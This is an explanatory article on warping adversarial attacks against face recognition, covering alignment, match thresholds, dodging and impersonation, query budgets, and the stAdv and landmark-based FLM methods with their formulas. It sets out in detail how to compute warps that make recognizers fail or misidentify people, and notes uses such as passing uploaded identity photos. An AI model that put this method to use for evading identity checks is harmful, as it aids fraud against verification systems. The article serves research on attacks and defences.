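# Warped face images as adversarial examples: image quality against number of queries in attacks on face recognition

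## What is a warping attack on face recognition, and what trade-off has been claimed?

Face recognition systems use a model called a recognizer to decide whose face an image shows, or whether two images show the same person. Phones use recognizers to unlock, banks and border agencies use them to check identities, and police use them to search for suspects. The best recognizers make very few mistakes on ordinary photographs but do much worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong while a person notices little or nothing unusual.

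A warping attack on face recognition shifts the eyes, nose, mouth or jaw in a digital photograph by a small amount, much as a photo-editing app slims a chin, so that the recognizer fails to identify the person or matches them to somebody else. Most adversarial images instead contain a faint pattern of added noise. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) showed that small shifts of this kind could make models misclassify handwritten digits and everyday objects. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to faces.

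### From photograph to decision

To compare two photographs, a face recognition system reduces each to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. Nearly all systems work this way, although their components differ.

First a detector finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. Another program then locates landmarks, which are named points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. Recognition can work with five of them (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the two mouth corners), while attacks that warp faces often use 68, enough to trace the jaw, eyebrows and lips. In the next step, called alignment, the system uses the landmarks to rotate, scale and shift the picture so that the eyes and mouth are in standard places, and it cuts out a small square, often 112 pixels on a side. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz,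 2026) reports that the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google model, on a standard set of news photographs rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which eliminated about two thirds of its errors.

The aligned crop then passes through a neural network, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (commonly 512) that represents the face. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and those of different people apart. ArcFace, a widely used training method, does this by enforcing an angular gap between identities. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the whole procedure, traces how a typical ArcFace system reduces about two million pixel values in a surveillance scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, then to 512 numbers, then to a single score. After detection and alignment, a warp can affect the score only by changing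 those 512 numbers.

The score is usually the cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$S = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

$S$ equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $S$ exceeds a match threshold, the system decides that the two faces belong to the same person. Some systems compute a distance instead. In *CipherFace* (2025), a design for encrypted face matching in the cloud, two faces match when the distance falls below the threshold.

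Operators choose the threshold, and their choices differ. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, uses ArcFace embeddings with a threshold of 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system that helps to find missing people, also uses ArcFace but sets the threshold at 0.72, after a trial on 200 pairs of images. A pair that scores 0.5 would count as the same person in the first system but not in the second.

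The operator of a face recognition system trades one kind of error against another. Marshalkin (2026) defines the standard terms in *Position*, a paper on whether age-estimation software handles biometric data. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. For most government identity checks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows at most one false match in 10,000 and recommends fewer than 5% false non-matches. The standard for the European Union's border system is one false match in 2,000 and fewer than 1% false non-matches.

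The threshold determines how far an attacker must move the match score. A strict threshold makes it easier to stop a face from matching its owner and harder to make it match a stranger, so a published success rate means little without the threshold used. The official error limits don't show how well a recognizer resists attack, because they describe ordinary photographs. A recognizer can meet them comfortably and still fail on an image built to defeat it.

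### What the attacker wants

Face recognition systems perform verification and identification. In verification, the system compares a new image with one stored image and decides whether both show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification, it compares the new image with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the closest match, or no match if nobody passes the threshold.

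Attacks on either job have one of two goals. Dodging, which some authors call "obfuscation", means altering an image so that the recognizer no longer identifies the person correctly. Impersonation means altering it so that the recognizer takes the person for somebody else. Papers draw the boundary between the two differently. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) call an attack impersonation only when the attacker has picked the victim beforehand, and count an arbitrary wrong name as dodging. In *RAF* (short for "recursive adversarial attack on face recognition"), Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi (2022) count any wrong name as impersonation and call an attack dodging only when the system recognizes nobody.

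In a gallery of 10,000 people, an attacker who will settle for any wrong name has 9,999 acceptable outcomes, while one who needs to be identified as a particular person has only one. Two papers can therefore both report an "impersonation rate" for tasks of very different difficulty.

Dodging also has two kinds of user. Dabouei and colleagues describe an attacker who submits an altered photograph when registering with an identification system, so that the system fails to recognize them afterward, perhaps for years. Dong and colleagues describe a person who wants protection from excessive surveillance. Such a person may worry about how companies collect face data, or about being misidentified. Marshalkin reports that Italian and French regulators each fined Clearview AI €20 million over its database of facial embeddings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance,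 Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. The same altered image can serve either kind of user, and the experiments measure only whether it works.

### What the attacker can see, and what a query costs

White-box attackers can read the model and compute its gradients, meaning how much the output would change for each tiny change in the input. They use the gradients to decide how to change the input at each step. Few real attackers have such access to a commercial system, but researchers study the case anyway. Xiao and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

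Black-box attackers see only a system's outputs, which vary in how much they reveal. A score output contains a similarity or confidence. If a small change to the image moves the score from 0.61 to 0.58, the attacker learns that the change helped, even though the decision is still a match. A hard-label output is the bare decision, which stays the same until the image crosses the threshold. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. Dong and colleagues tested their attack on a public Tencent verification service that returned a similarity score, but they set a match threshold of 90 themselves and let their algorithm use only the resulting yes or no. Kasichainula and colleagues call their setting "decision-based", the usual term for hard labels, yet say that the target also provides confidence scores.

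Black-box attackers can also build the altered image against a surrogate model, which they own and can inspect, and hope for transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another.

A query is one image submitted to the target recognizer, whose answer the attacker sees. Images tested on a surrogate do not count. Each query takes time, risks detection, and may cost money, since commercial services charge for use. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives efficiency and inconspicuousness as reasons to keep the number of queries low. Services can also cut an attacker off. NIST's digital identity guidelines require services to limit failed password attempts. A similar limit on face logins would affect impersonation most, because every unsuccessful impersonation attempt is a failed login.

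Researchers assume very different query budgets. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries per image in the laboratory and 10,000 against the Tencent service. In their hardest test, Kasichainula and colleagues assumed a system that accepts three queries from each user in a given period. Making 10,000 queries takes less than three hours at one query a second, but more than nine years at three a day.

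### Moving pixels instead of repainting them

Write $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one. An additive attack computes

$$x' = x + e$$

where $e$ holds a small change for each colour value of each pixel. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels that makes 37,632 numbers, and the attacker can set each without regard to its neighbours. Dabouei and colleagues observe that this independence often leaves fine-grained noise in the image, which a defender can look for and remove.

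A geometric attack fetches each pixel of the new image from a slightly shifted place in the old one:

$$x'(u, v) = x(u + \Delta u,\; v + \Delta v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions, and the list of all the shifts $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ is the displacement field. A shifted position often falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels and gives the closest the most weight. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100, its right-hand neighbour has 200, and the shift is a quarter of a pixel to the right, the new value is $0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 200 = 125$.

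Xiao and colleagues gave every pixel its own shift, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels moved differently. Dabouei and colleagues shifted only the 68 landmarks, which takes 136 numbers, and let the rest of the face follow smoothly.

Any altered image can be written as the original plus a difference $e$, so additive and geometric attacks differ in which images the attacker can reach and what counts as a small step. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. A viewer would notice no change, but the pixel-by-pixel difference is large because at every edge a dark value now sits where a light one was. An additive attack with a tight limit on pixel changes could never produce that picture, but a geometric attack can do so by moving every pixel the same tiny distance.

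Warping also differs from "morphing" as the term is used in passport security. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a NIST guide for agencies that issue or check documents, defines a morph as a combination of two or more faces in one photograph. Two people can then travel on one passport, because the photograph resembles each of them closely enough to satisfy a border guard and a recognizer. A warped image contains only one person's face. But one of the earlier warping methods that Kasichainula and colleagues discuss is called the "adversarial morphing attack", even though it works by displacing parts of a face.

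### A file or a face before a camera

Everything described so far happens inside an image file. Wang and colleagues distinguish such digital attacks, which alter the picture after capture, from physical ones, which use printed glasses, hats, stickers, make-up or projected light to alter what the camera sees. Changes computed for a file tend to work poorly in the physical world, because printing shifts colours and loses detail, and a second camera adds its own angle, lighting and resolution. A warp is even harder to reproduce physically, because people cannot move their facial features to match it.

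Altered images matter where people supply their own pictures, such as postal passport applications, profile photographs and uploads to cloud services. Ngan and Grother say morphs are a threat where users submit their own photographs, and much less of one where the agency can trust the capture. The same should hold for warps, because they also require someone to edit the picture before it reaches the recognizer.

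Online identity checks fall somewhere in between. NIST's guidelines describe comparing the applicant's face with verified evidence, such as an identity document, and testing that a real person is present. To get a warped image past such a check, an attacker would have to feed the file into the system in place of the camera's picture, which is called an injection attack. The newest edition of the guidelines adds requirements for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

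Almost all the evidence on warped faces comes from tests on image files. Dabouei and colleagues passed their images directly to a model, and Kasichainula and colleagues submitted theirs to models and online services. A high success rate in such tests is good evidence that the attack works on uploaded images, but weak evidence that it would work against a camera at a door.

### The claimed trade-off

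Kasichainula and colleagues claimed in 2022 that geometric attacks on face recognition either produce poor images or need a huge number of queries to produce a good one. Image quality here means how natural the altered face looks and how close it stays to the original. They presented their own attack, which warps one facial feature after another and stops within a handful of queries, as a way to avoid this trade-off. Later sections compare the claim with the published experiments.

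## Why can a small warp change the machine's answer while people still see the same face?

The trade-off that Kasichainula and colleagues describe arises because recognizers and people respond to faces differently. An attacker needs a warp small enough not to bother a viewer but large enough to change the recognizer's answer. Such warps exist because recognizers are very sensitive to certain movements of the facial features, while people tolerate a good deal of movement. How much recognizers depend on geometry in general is less clear, and experiments have given conflicting results.

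### Which part of a warp survives alignment

Alignment cancels part of a warp before the network computes an embedding. Ebrahimi Saadabadi, Rahimi Malakshan and colleagues (2024), in *ARoFace*, describe its purpose as reducing differences in geometry that have nothing to do with identity. In its common form, with one scale for both directions, it amounts to

$$q = sRp + t$$

Here $p$ is the position of a landmark in the photograph and $q$ its position in the crop. The program computes the scale $s$, the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the five landmarks and their standard places, called the template.

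A template for a 112-pixel crop might put the eyes at (38, 52) and (74, 52), the tip of the nose at (56, 72) and the mouth corners at (42, 92) and (70, 92). If an attacker moves the whole face 5 pixels to the right, all five landmarks move with it, and the program shifts the picture back by 5 pixels, so the crop comes out as before. If the attacker enlarges the face by 20%, the program sets the scale $s$ to $1/1.2$ (about 0.83). It undoes a rotation in the same way. Only a little blur from the interpolation remains.

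Now suppose the attacker moves only the nose, again by 5 pixels to the right. The average position of the five landmarks moves 1 pixel to the right, so the best fit shifts the whole face 1 pixel to the left and shrinks it by less than 1%. The nose ends up 4 pixels to the right of its place, and the eyes and mouth end up about 1 pixel to the left of theirs. Relative to the eyes, the nose is still almost exactly 5 pixels too far to the right.

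Alignment also does not remove a sideways stretch. If the attacker widens the face by 10% without changing its height, no single scale can correct both directions, and the best compromise leaves the face about 6% too wide and 4% too short. Some systems use a more flexible map that scales height and width separately, which would remove the stretch but leave the nose off-centre. Alignment doesn't correct changes to the jaw or eyebrows either, because none of its five landmarks lies there. An attacker who moves 68 landmarks has 136 numbers to choose, and shifting, rotating and scaling remove only four degrees of freedom.

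This assumes that the system finds the landmarks correctly. Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues tested two large recognizers on aligned faces to which they had added small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. These misalignments did little harm with sharp images. With poor images, the share of genuine pairs that the recognizers accepted fell by more than 50%, at a threshold allowing one false match in 100,000. So a recognizer may well fail on a shifted face in a blurred surveillance frame, but in a clear portrait an attacker has to change the arrangement of the features.

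### How confidence falls as features move

Dabouei and colleagues measured how that arrangement affects a recognizer's output. They trained a version of FaceNet to name the people in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. They then defined eight variables. Four were positions: the horizontal distance between the eyes (each with its eyebrow), the vertical position of the eyes and eyebrows, and the horizontal positions of the nose and the mouth. The other four were the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes. Starting from photographs that the model classified correctly, they varied one variable at a time and recorded the probability the model gave to the right name.

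Averaged over all the people, this probability peaked near the true geometry for each variable and fell on both sides. Dabouei and colleagues describe the model's response around the true geometry as close to linear, which makes an attack easy. The gradient at the starting point then remains a good guide to how the probability changes some distance away. If the response were irregular, a step chosen from that gradient could raise the probability instead of lowering it.

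Small movements also add up. Let $F$ be the model's confidence in the true identity, measured in log-odds, and let $g_i$ be the change in $F$ when landmark coordinate $i$ moves by one pixel. For small displacements $f_i$,

$$F(p + f) \approx F(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{136} g_i f_i$$

If no coordinate may move by more than one pixel, the attacker does best to move each one a full pixel in whichever direction lowers $F$. Suppose, for illustration, that every $g_i$ has a size of 0.05. The 136 contributions add up to a drop of 6.8, enough to lower the model's confidence in the right person from 98% to about 5%. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\sqrt{136} \times 0.05$, or about 0.58. A drop of that size would lower the confidence from 98% to about 96%. A recognizer can therefore fail on a chosen one-pixel warp even if random one-pixel shifts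 barely affect it.

One complication is that the slope at the top of a smooth peak is zero, so a gradient taken exactly there would give no direction to move in. But a single photograph probably rarely sits at the top of its own peak in all 136 coordinates at once, which the averaged curves don't show.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Dabouei and colleagues draw from it. It covers one model family, from 2018, and a model that picks from a fixed list of names, whereas most current systems compare the embeddings of people who were not in the training data. The test photographs came from the model's training collection. A model's confidence in such a photograph would probably drop after almost any alteration, so a peak at the original geometry is weak evidence that geometry matters more than, say, lighting. The experiment did not compare geometric changes with other alterations.

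### Do recognizers rely on shape or on texture?

*Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions*, a psychological study, defines the shape of a face as the geometrical relationship between its landmarks, including the form of each feature, the distances between features and the overall outline. Texture, in the loose sense used in computer vision, means the colours and fine patterns of the skin, lips and eyes. A warp changes the shape and moves the texture with it, leaving the texture mostly unchanged.

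Two studies from 2018 gave good reason to expect recognizers to ignore shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, found that networks trained to recognize objects rely on surface texture, so that a cat's fur counts for more than its outline. Xu, Zhan and colleagues reported something similar for faces in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*. They trained a ten-layer network to tell apart 2,000 computer-generated people, whose shape and texture they could vary separately, and it identified over 99.9% of the test images correctly. They then generated 10,000 random variations of the shape and of the texture for two of these people. The network still recognized every face with an altered shape, while altered textures cut its accuracy by about 55%. Even when the shape noise was five times as strong as the variation that defined an identity,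 which made the faces grotesque, the network identified one person correctly 97% of the time and the other 94%.

Warping would be a hopeless attack if all recognizers behaved like this, but the test is weak evidence that they do. The network was small, and Xu and colleagues tested it on two synthetic people. Its training images also showed every person with seven expressions, which move the features about and so could have trained it to rely less on shape. Most importantly, the noise was random, and the calculation above shows that a network can tolerate random distortion and still be fooled by a distortion chosen to fool it.

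Later experiments found more reliance on shape. In *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) laid the same facial texture over different three-dimensional head models, using three sets of 1,000 synthetic identities and three sets of 1,000 real ones. A recognizer trained on real photographs matched two images with the same texture less reliably when the head shapes differed. The effect grew as the head turned toward profile and was weakest in frontal views, as in passport photographs.

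The experiment closest to a warping attack is by Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*. In frontal photographs of 48 women, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, and the mouth up or down, until the experimenter could just notice a difference. For comparison, they replaced the eyes or mouth with those of another woman. They ran the images through two recognizers with very different designs and measured the cosine distance between opposite versions of each face, such as those with the mouth raised and lowered.

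In both recognizers, moving facial features changed the embeddings more than replacing them did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect. Part of this difference arose because moving features also changed the pixels somewhat more than replacing them did. Strehle and colleagues therefore compared distances between raw pixels with distances between embeddings. The networks amplified differences in spacing but left differences in the features themselves about the same size.

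*What makes you, you?* (Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this, but its results are mainly about what facial parts look like. It pasted one person's eyes, nose or mouth into photographs of another and tested a recognizer on the edited photographs. The recognizer identified the original person in 96% of the untouched photographs, about 92% of those with a new nose or mouth, and 33% of those with new eyes and eyebrows. Three other networks, which compared the images with a gallery of 50 people, lost less accuracy overall, but they too lost the most with new eyes. Because the method fits each borrowed part to the geometry of the receiving face, the results leave open what happens when the parts move.

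Recognizers evidently use both kinds of information, in proportions that depend on the network, its training and the test. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who reconstructed faces from embeddings and concluded that recognizers prioritize the jawline and facial proportions over expression and pose. Strehle and colleagues' findings deserve the most weight for warping attacks, because their study moved features in real photographs by barely visible amounts. However, they reported distances between embeddings and did not test whether any face stopped being matched to the right person.

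Leroy and colleagues report that, for one ArcFace model, the embeddings of two photographs of the same person were on average 0.29 apart in cosine distance (one minus the similarity), and those of different people 1.00 apart. *City Sentinel* uses a similarity threshold of 0.35, so a pair stops matching at a distance of 0.65. These figures suggest that a dodging warp would have to add about 0.36 to the distance between an average same-person pair. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses a threshold of 0.72, which puts the limit at 0.28, so the average same-person pair would fail to match even without a warp.

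### What people tolerate

People can recognize faces even when they are heavily distorted. *Tolerance for distorted faces* (Sandford and Burton, 2014) describes a 2002 experiment in which Hole, George, Eaves and Rasek stretched photographs of faces to twice their height without changing the width. People recognized the stretched faces as quickly and accurately as the originals. Sandford, Burton and White (2013), in *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, also tested sheared and twisted faces, asking people whether each face was familiar. Accuracy held up in every condition, although the distortions affected how quickly people answered. Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces* describes an experiment by Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues in which flattening or thinning celebrities' faces by as much as 80% made almost no difference to accuracy.

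People also don't seem to know the exact proportions of a face. Sandford and Burton asked viewers to restore distorted faces to their correct shape, and the viewers were off by 8% to 13%. The task was no easier with familiar faces than with strangers' faces, as it should have been if people recognized acquaintances by the distances between features. Sandford and Burton present the results as a challenge to that theory, and Burton, Schweinberger and Jenkins (2015) set out the broader case against it in *Arguments Against a Configural Processing Account of Familiar Face Recognition*.

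These experiments are an imperfect guide to warping attacks, because a stretch alters the whole face in a regular way. The eyes, nose and mouth keep their order and their relative spacing along each axis, and a viewer may correct for the stretch as when looking at a poster from the side. An attack moves features relative to one another. *Facing distortion* (Cui and Bex, 2025) tested a more similar kind of warp. Cui and Bex shifted the pixels of unfamiliar faces in irregular waves of a chosen width, and eight people picked which of four warped faces showed the same person as an undistorted photograph. Relative to the width of the waves, people tolerated the least displacement when there were four to eight waves across the face, a scale that Cui and Bex link to the distance between the eyes. People are thus most easily confused at about the scale on which a landmark attack works. The sample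 was small, but the pattern was fairly consistent across participants.

People can recognize a familiar face despite marked distortion, as Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020) note in *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*. Yet when the researchers blended a familiar face with a stranger's, viewers had a narrower boundary for the familiar identity than in blends of two strangers. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* also reports that familiarity makes people more sensitive to distortions, although the study used only ten base faces and showed them repeatedly. A friend would therefore recognize the person in a warped photograph at once, but might also feel that something is wrong with it.

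An official who checks a passport photograph, unlike someone who knows the person, has no memory of the face that could reveal a nose 3 pixels out of place. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even under good conditions, and changes in viewpoint, expression or lighting make them worse at it. A warped image can therefore pass because the official cannot tell whether it shows the same person. This is much less impressive than producing a warped image in which someone who knows the person still recognizes them.

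### Why a small warp looks like an ordinary photograph

The positions and shapes of facial features vary between unaltered photographs of the same person. A smile widens the mouth, and age and weight reshape the cheeks and jaw. Camera distance also changes how the face looks, though Noyes and Jenkins, who studied this effect, point out that most research has dealt with viewing angle, expression and lighting. Suppose the tip of the nose is 3 centimetres nearer to the camera than the eyes. A selfie taken from 30 centimetres makes the nose appear 10% larger relative to the eyes than it really is, while a photograph taken from 3 metres makes it appear 1% larger.

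Turning the head shifts facial features in an image, much as a small warp does. If the eyes are 6.3 centimetres apart and the template puts them 36 pixels apart, a turn of 10 degrees moves the tip of the nose about 3 pixels sideways relative to the eyes. A warp that moves the nose by 3 pixels is therefore within the range that viewers see every day, and they have no original to compare it with.

Recognizers also cope with turned heads and smiles, yet they can fail on a warp of the same size, probably in large part because of their training. Leroy and colleagues fine-tuned several recognizers on synthetic faces in which a single attribute varied, and each became less sensitive to that attribute. A recognizer thus learns to ignore the kinds of variation in its training images. Training sets contain many pictures of turned heads, in which all the features move together and the shading changes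 to match. An attacker can instead combine a slightly lower left eye with a slightly wider nose in a way that no pose or expression produces.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked, then tested how well six networks predicted the arrangements. All six did about equally well on randomly chosen frontal faces. On pairs designed to make the networks disagree with one another, even the best network fell further short of the best score possible given how much people's judgments varied. These results suggest that a network's agreement with people on ordinary faces is a poor guide to its agreement on optimized faces, although the study did not try to fool a recognizer.

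### Are warped faces natural images?

Dabouei and colleagues make the stronger claim that their altered faces "completely lie on the manifold of natural images" and are therefore extremely hard to detect. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels is a point in a space of 37,632 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of faces fill only a thin region, which researchers picture as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Turning a head or changing its expression moves the image along this surface, while adding independent noise to every pixel pushes it off. Under their claim, a warp also moves the image along the surface, so each altered image could have been a genuine photograph.

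A smooth warp keeps neighbouring pixels together, so small patches of skin and hair still look like skin and hair. But moving pixels does not guarantee a natural result, since shuffling a portrait's pixels can turn it into static. Even a gentle warp leaves traces that a camera would not. The shadows around a reshaped nose stay as they were, straight lines in the background may bend, and enlarged areas look softer than their surroundings.

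Dabouei and colleagues write that repeated steps of their basic attack can severely distort a face, so they developed a second version that moves whole features together. Such distortion is hard to reconcile with the word "completely". They did not ask people to tell warped faces from untouched ones, or train a detector to do it. Their images often fooled recognizers that had been hardened against adversarial noise, but this does not show that the images look natural, because a recognizer can fail as easily on an unnatural image as on a natural one.

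Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 attack, make a similar claim about faces that they shifted, rotated and rescaled as a whole to train a recognizer. The claim is far more believable for these changes, because real systems routinely produce slightly misaligned crops. They still limit the displacement, since an unrestricted search could erase the face.

A warped face can also look natural but resemble a different person. If geometry carries as much information about identity as Dabouei and colleagues maintain, changing the nose and jaw might produce a convincing image of somebody else, and a recognizer would be correct to reject it. Xu and colleagues observed that their random changes of shape looked to people like slightly different individuals, while changes of texture did not. To show that a warp has fooled a recognizer, researchers therefore need viewers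 to confirm that the face still belongs to the same person, but Dabouei and colleagues did not ask viewers to do this.

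## How is a warp computed when the attacker has the model?

A white-box attacker warps the photograph slightly, runs the recognizer on the result, uses the recognizer's gradients to determine how to adjust the warp, and repeats these steps until the recognizer gives a wrong answer. Researchers have used this method to move each pixel separately, to move the 68 facial landmarks, and to move whole features such as the nose. The choice affects how long the computation takes and how the final face looks.

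### A displacement for every pixel

Xiao and colleagues called their attack stAdv. It gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical shift, which makes 25,088 numbers for a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The attack searches for the displacement field $f$ that minimizes

$$L_{adv}(x, f) + \tau L_{flow}(f)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A classifier gives each label a raw score and picks the highest. $L_{adv}$ is the gap between the attacker's label and the best-scoring other label, and it falls to zero once the attacker's label is in front. The second term is a penalty on uneven movement:

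$$L_{flow}(f) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $q$ runs over the neighbours of pixel $p$. The weight $\tau$, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets how much smoothness matters relative to attack success.

Bilinear interpolation lets the program compute gradients for the shifts. Take again a pixel with brightness 100 whose right-hand neighbour has brightness 200. Moving the sampling point a hundredth of a pixel to the right raises the new value by 1. The program multiplies that change by the model's sensitivity to the pixel to get the shift's effect on the loss. Where neighbouring pixels have the same brightness, a small shift changes nothing, so the attack has to work along edges and in other places with contrast. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of digits and objects.

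Sliding the whole picture sideways adds nothing to this penalty because all neighbours move together, while neighbours that jitter in different directions add a lot. However, the penalty sums the differences without squaring them, so it penalises a sudden tear no more than a gradual stretch that moves the two sides of the picture equally far apart. The penalty therefore did not guarantee the smooth flows that Xiao and colleagues show, which the search happened to find.

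stAdv minimizes the loss with the L-BFGS solver. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current slope, while L-BFGS also estimates the curvature of the loss from the last few gradients, which helps it choose better steps. The solver shortens each step until the loss falls far enough, and it has to run the model again for every length it tries. Dabouei and colleagues call this computation the critical limitation of stAdv. They attribute it to the large number of displacements, which makes the loss a complicated function with many local minima.

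When the attacker chose the wrong label beforehand, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of handwritten digits against each of three models, and on 98.8% and 99.6% of small colour photographs against two others. To test how the images looked, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people pairs of everyday photographs, one original and one warped, side by side for two seconds, and asked which was more realistic. People picked the warped image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could see no difference. None of these tests involved face recognition, and viewers may well be less tolerant of warping in a face than in other objects.

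A second attack from the same year, *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018), suggests that moving every pixel need not be slow. *ADef* treats the gap between the scores of the right label and a wrong one as a linear function of the displacements. It computes the smallest displacement field that would close the gap, smooths it with a blur, applies it and repeats. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it fooled two standard networks on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images they had classified correctly. It took about four steps on average, and the largest displacement was typically about 0.6 pixels. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because *ADef* accepted any wrong label, which is easier than reaching a chosen one. Still, much of stAdv's slowness probably comes from its solver, L-BFGS. A later attack of the same family, *SSTA* (2023), also displaces every pixel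 but replaces L-BFGS with AdamW, a simpler optimizer common in training neural networks.

### Moving only the landmarks

Dabouei and colleagues reduced the problem by moving 68 landmarks instead of all the pixels. They called the result fast landmark manipulation, or FLM. A program called Dlib finds the landmarks $p_1, \ldots, p_{68}$, and the attack gives each a displacement $f_i = (\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$:

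$$p_i^{adv} = p_i + f_i$$

Dabouei and colleagues used a thin plate spline to work out how the skin between the landmarks moves. The name refers to a thin sheet of metal. When fixed at certain heights in certain places, the sheet settles into the shape that passes through those points with the least bending. In a warp, the sheet's height at each landmark is the landmark's new horizontal position, and the height of a second sheet is its new vertical position.

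In formulas, the new horizontal position of a point $(u, v)$ is

$$g(u, v) = a_1 + a_u u + a_v v + \sum_{i=1}^{68} w_i\, r_i^2 \ln r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from $(u, v)$ to landmark $i$. The first three terms can shift, stretch, shear or rotate the whole image but cannot bend it. All the bending comes from the sum, in which each landmark has a weight $w_i$. There are 71 unknowns: 68 weights and three coefficients. The requirement that every landmark arrive exactly at its new place supplies 68 equations, and three more prevent the weighted sum from imitating a plain shift or stretch. A computer solves the system almost instantly, then does the same for the vertical direction, for 142 parameters in all.

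If every landmark moves 3 pixels to the right, all the weights are zero and the spline shifts the whole picture by the same amount. If only the nose landmarks move, the weights are not zero, and the nose shifts while the eyes and mouth stay in place and the skin between them and the nose stretches or contracts. The forehead and hair have no landmarks, so the spline extrapolates there from the eyebrows and jaw.

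To fill in the new image, the program also needs a reverse map, which maps each new pixel to a position in the old image. It can get one by fitting the spline from the new landmark positions back to the old ones. It then computes each pixel's colour by bilinear interpolation.

The attack needs a measure of success. Dabouei and colleagues took the usual training loss of a classifier, $J$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the recognizer gives to the right name. When the recognizer is 98% sure of the right person, $J$ is 0.02. At 5% it is 3.0. Training pushes $J$ down and the attack pushes it up, minus a penalty for large displacements:

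$$L = J - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{68} \sum_{i=1}^{68} (\Delta u_i^2 + \Delta v_i^2)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 100, with coordinates running from $-1$ to $1$ across the image, so one pixel of a 112-pixel crop is about 0.018 units. If the penalty uses the same units, moving every landmark one pixel both horizontally and vertically adds 0.064 to the penalty, which is small compared with a possible gain of 3. Moving them all 5 pixels in each direction adds 1.6, about half of that gain.

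The attack then repeats one update:

$$f \leftarrow f + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ has 136 entries, one for each landmark coordinate. The program computes it by tracing the effect of a landmark's movement through the spline to the pixels, then through the network to the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every coordinate moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Dabouei and colleagues took the idea from the fast gradient sign method, an additive attack that does the same with pixel values. They justify it on the grounds that the recognizer responds almost linearly around the true geometry.

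### Why free landmarks distort a face

FLM does not constrain neighboring landmarks to move together. The gradient may point left for one corner of the nostril and right for a point beside it. The two then move $2\epsilon$ apart after one update, and may move $10\epsilon$ apart after five. Because the update ignores the size of the gradient, a landmark that hardly affects the recognizer moves just as far as one that affects it strongly.

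The penalty does little to prevent this, since it depends only on how far each landmark moves. Shifting the whole mouth 2 pixels to the right would leave it looking ordinary, but it receives the same penalty as moving the mouth's landmarks 2 pixels alternately left and right, which would make the outline ragged. The penalty in stAdv compares neighbouring displacements, so it would be much larger for the alternating movement.

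The thin plate spline can't correct a bad arrangement of landmarks either, because it has to pass through every one. It spreads the distortion smoothly over the surrounding skin. Where landmarks are close together, even small differences in how they move can damage the image. When a mouth is closed, for example, the landmarks on the inner edges of the upper and lower lips almost coincide. If the upper one moves down a pixel and the lower one moves up a pixel, they change places, and the spline folds the image over on itself.

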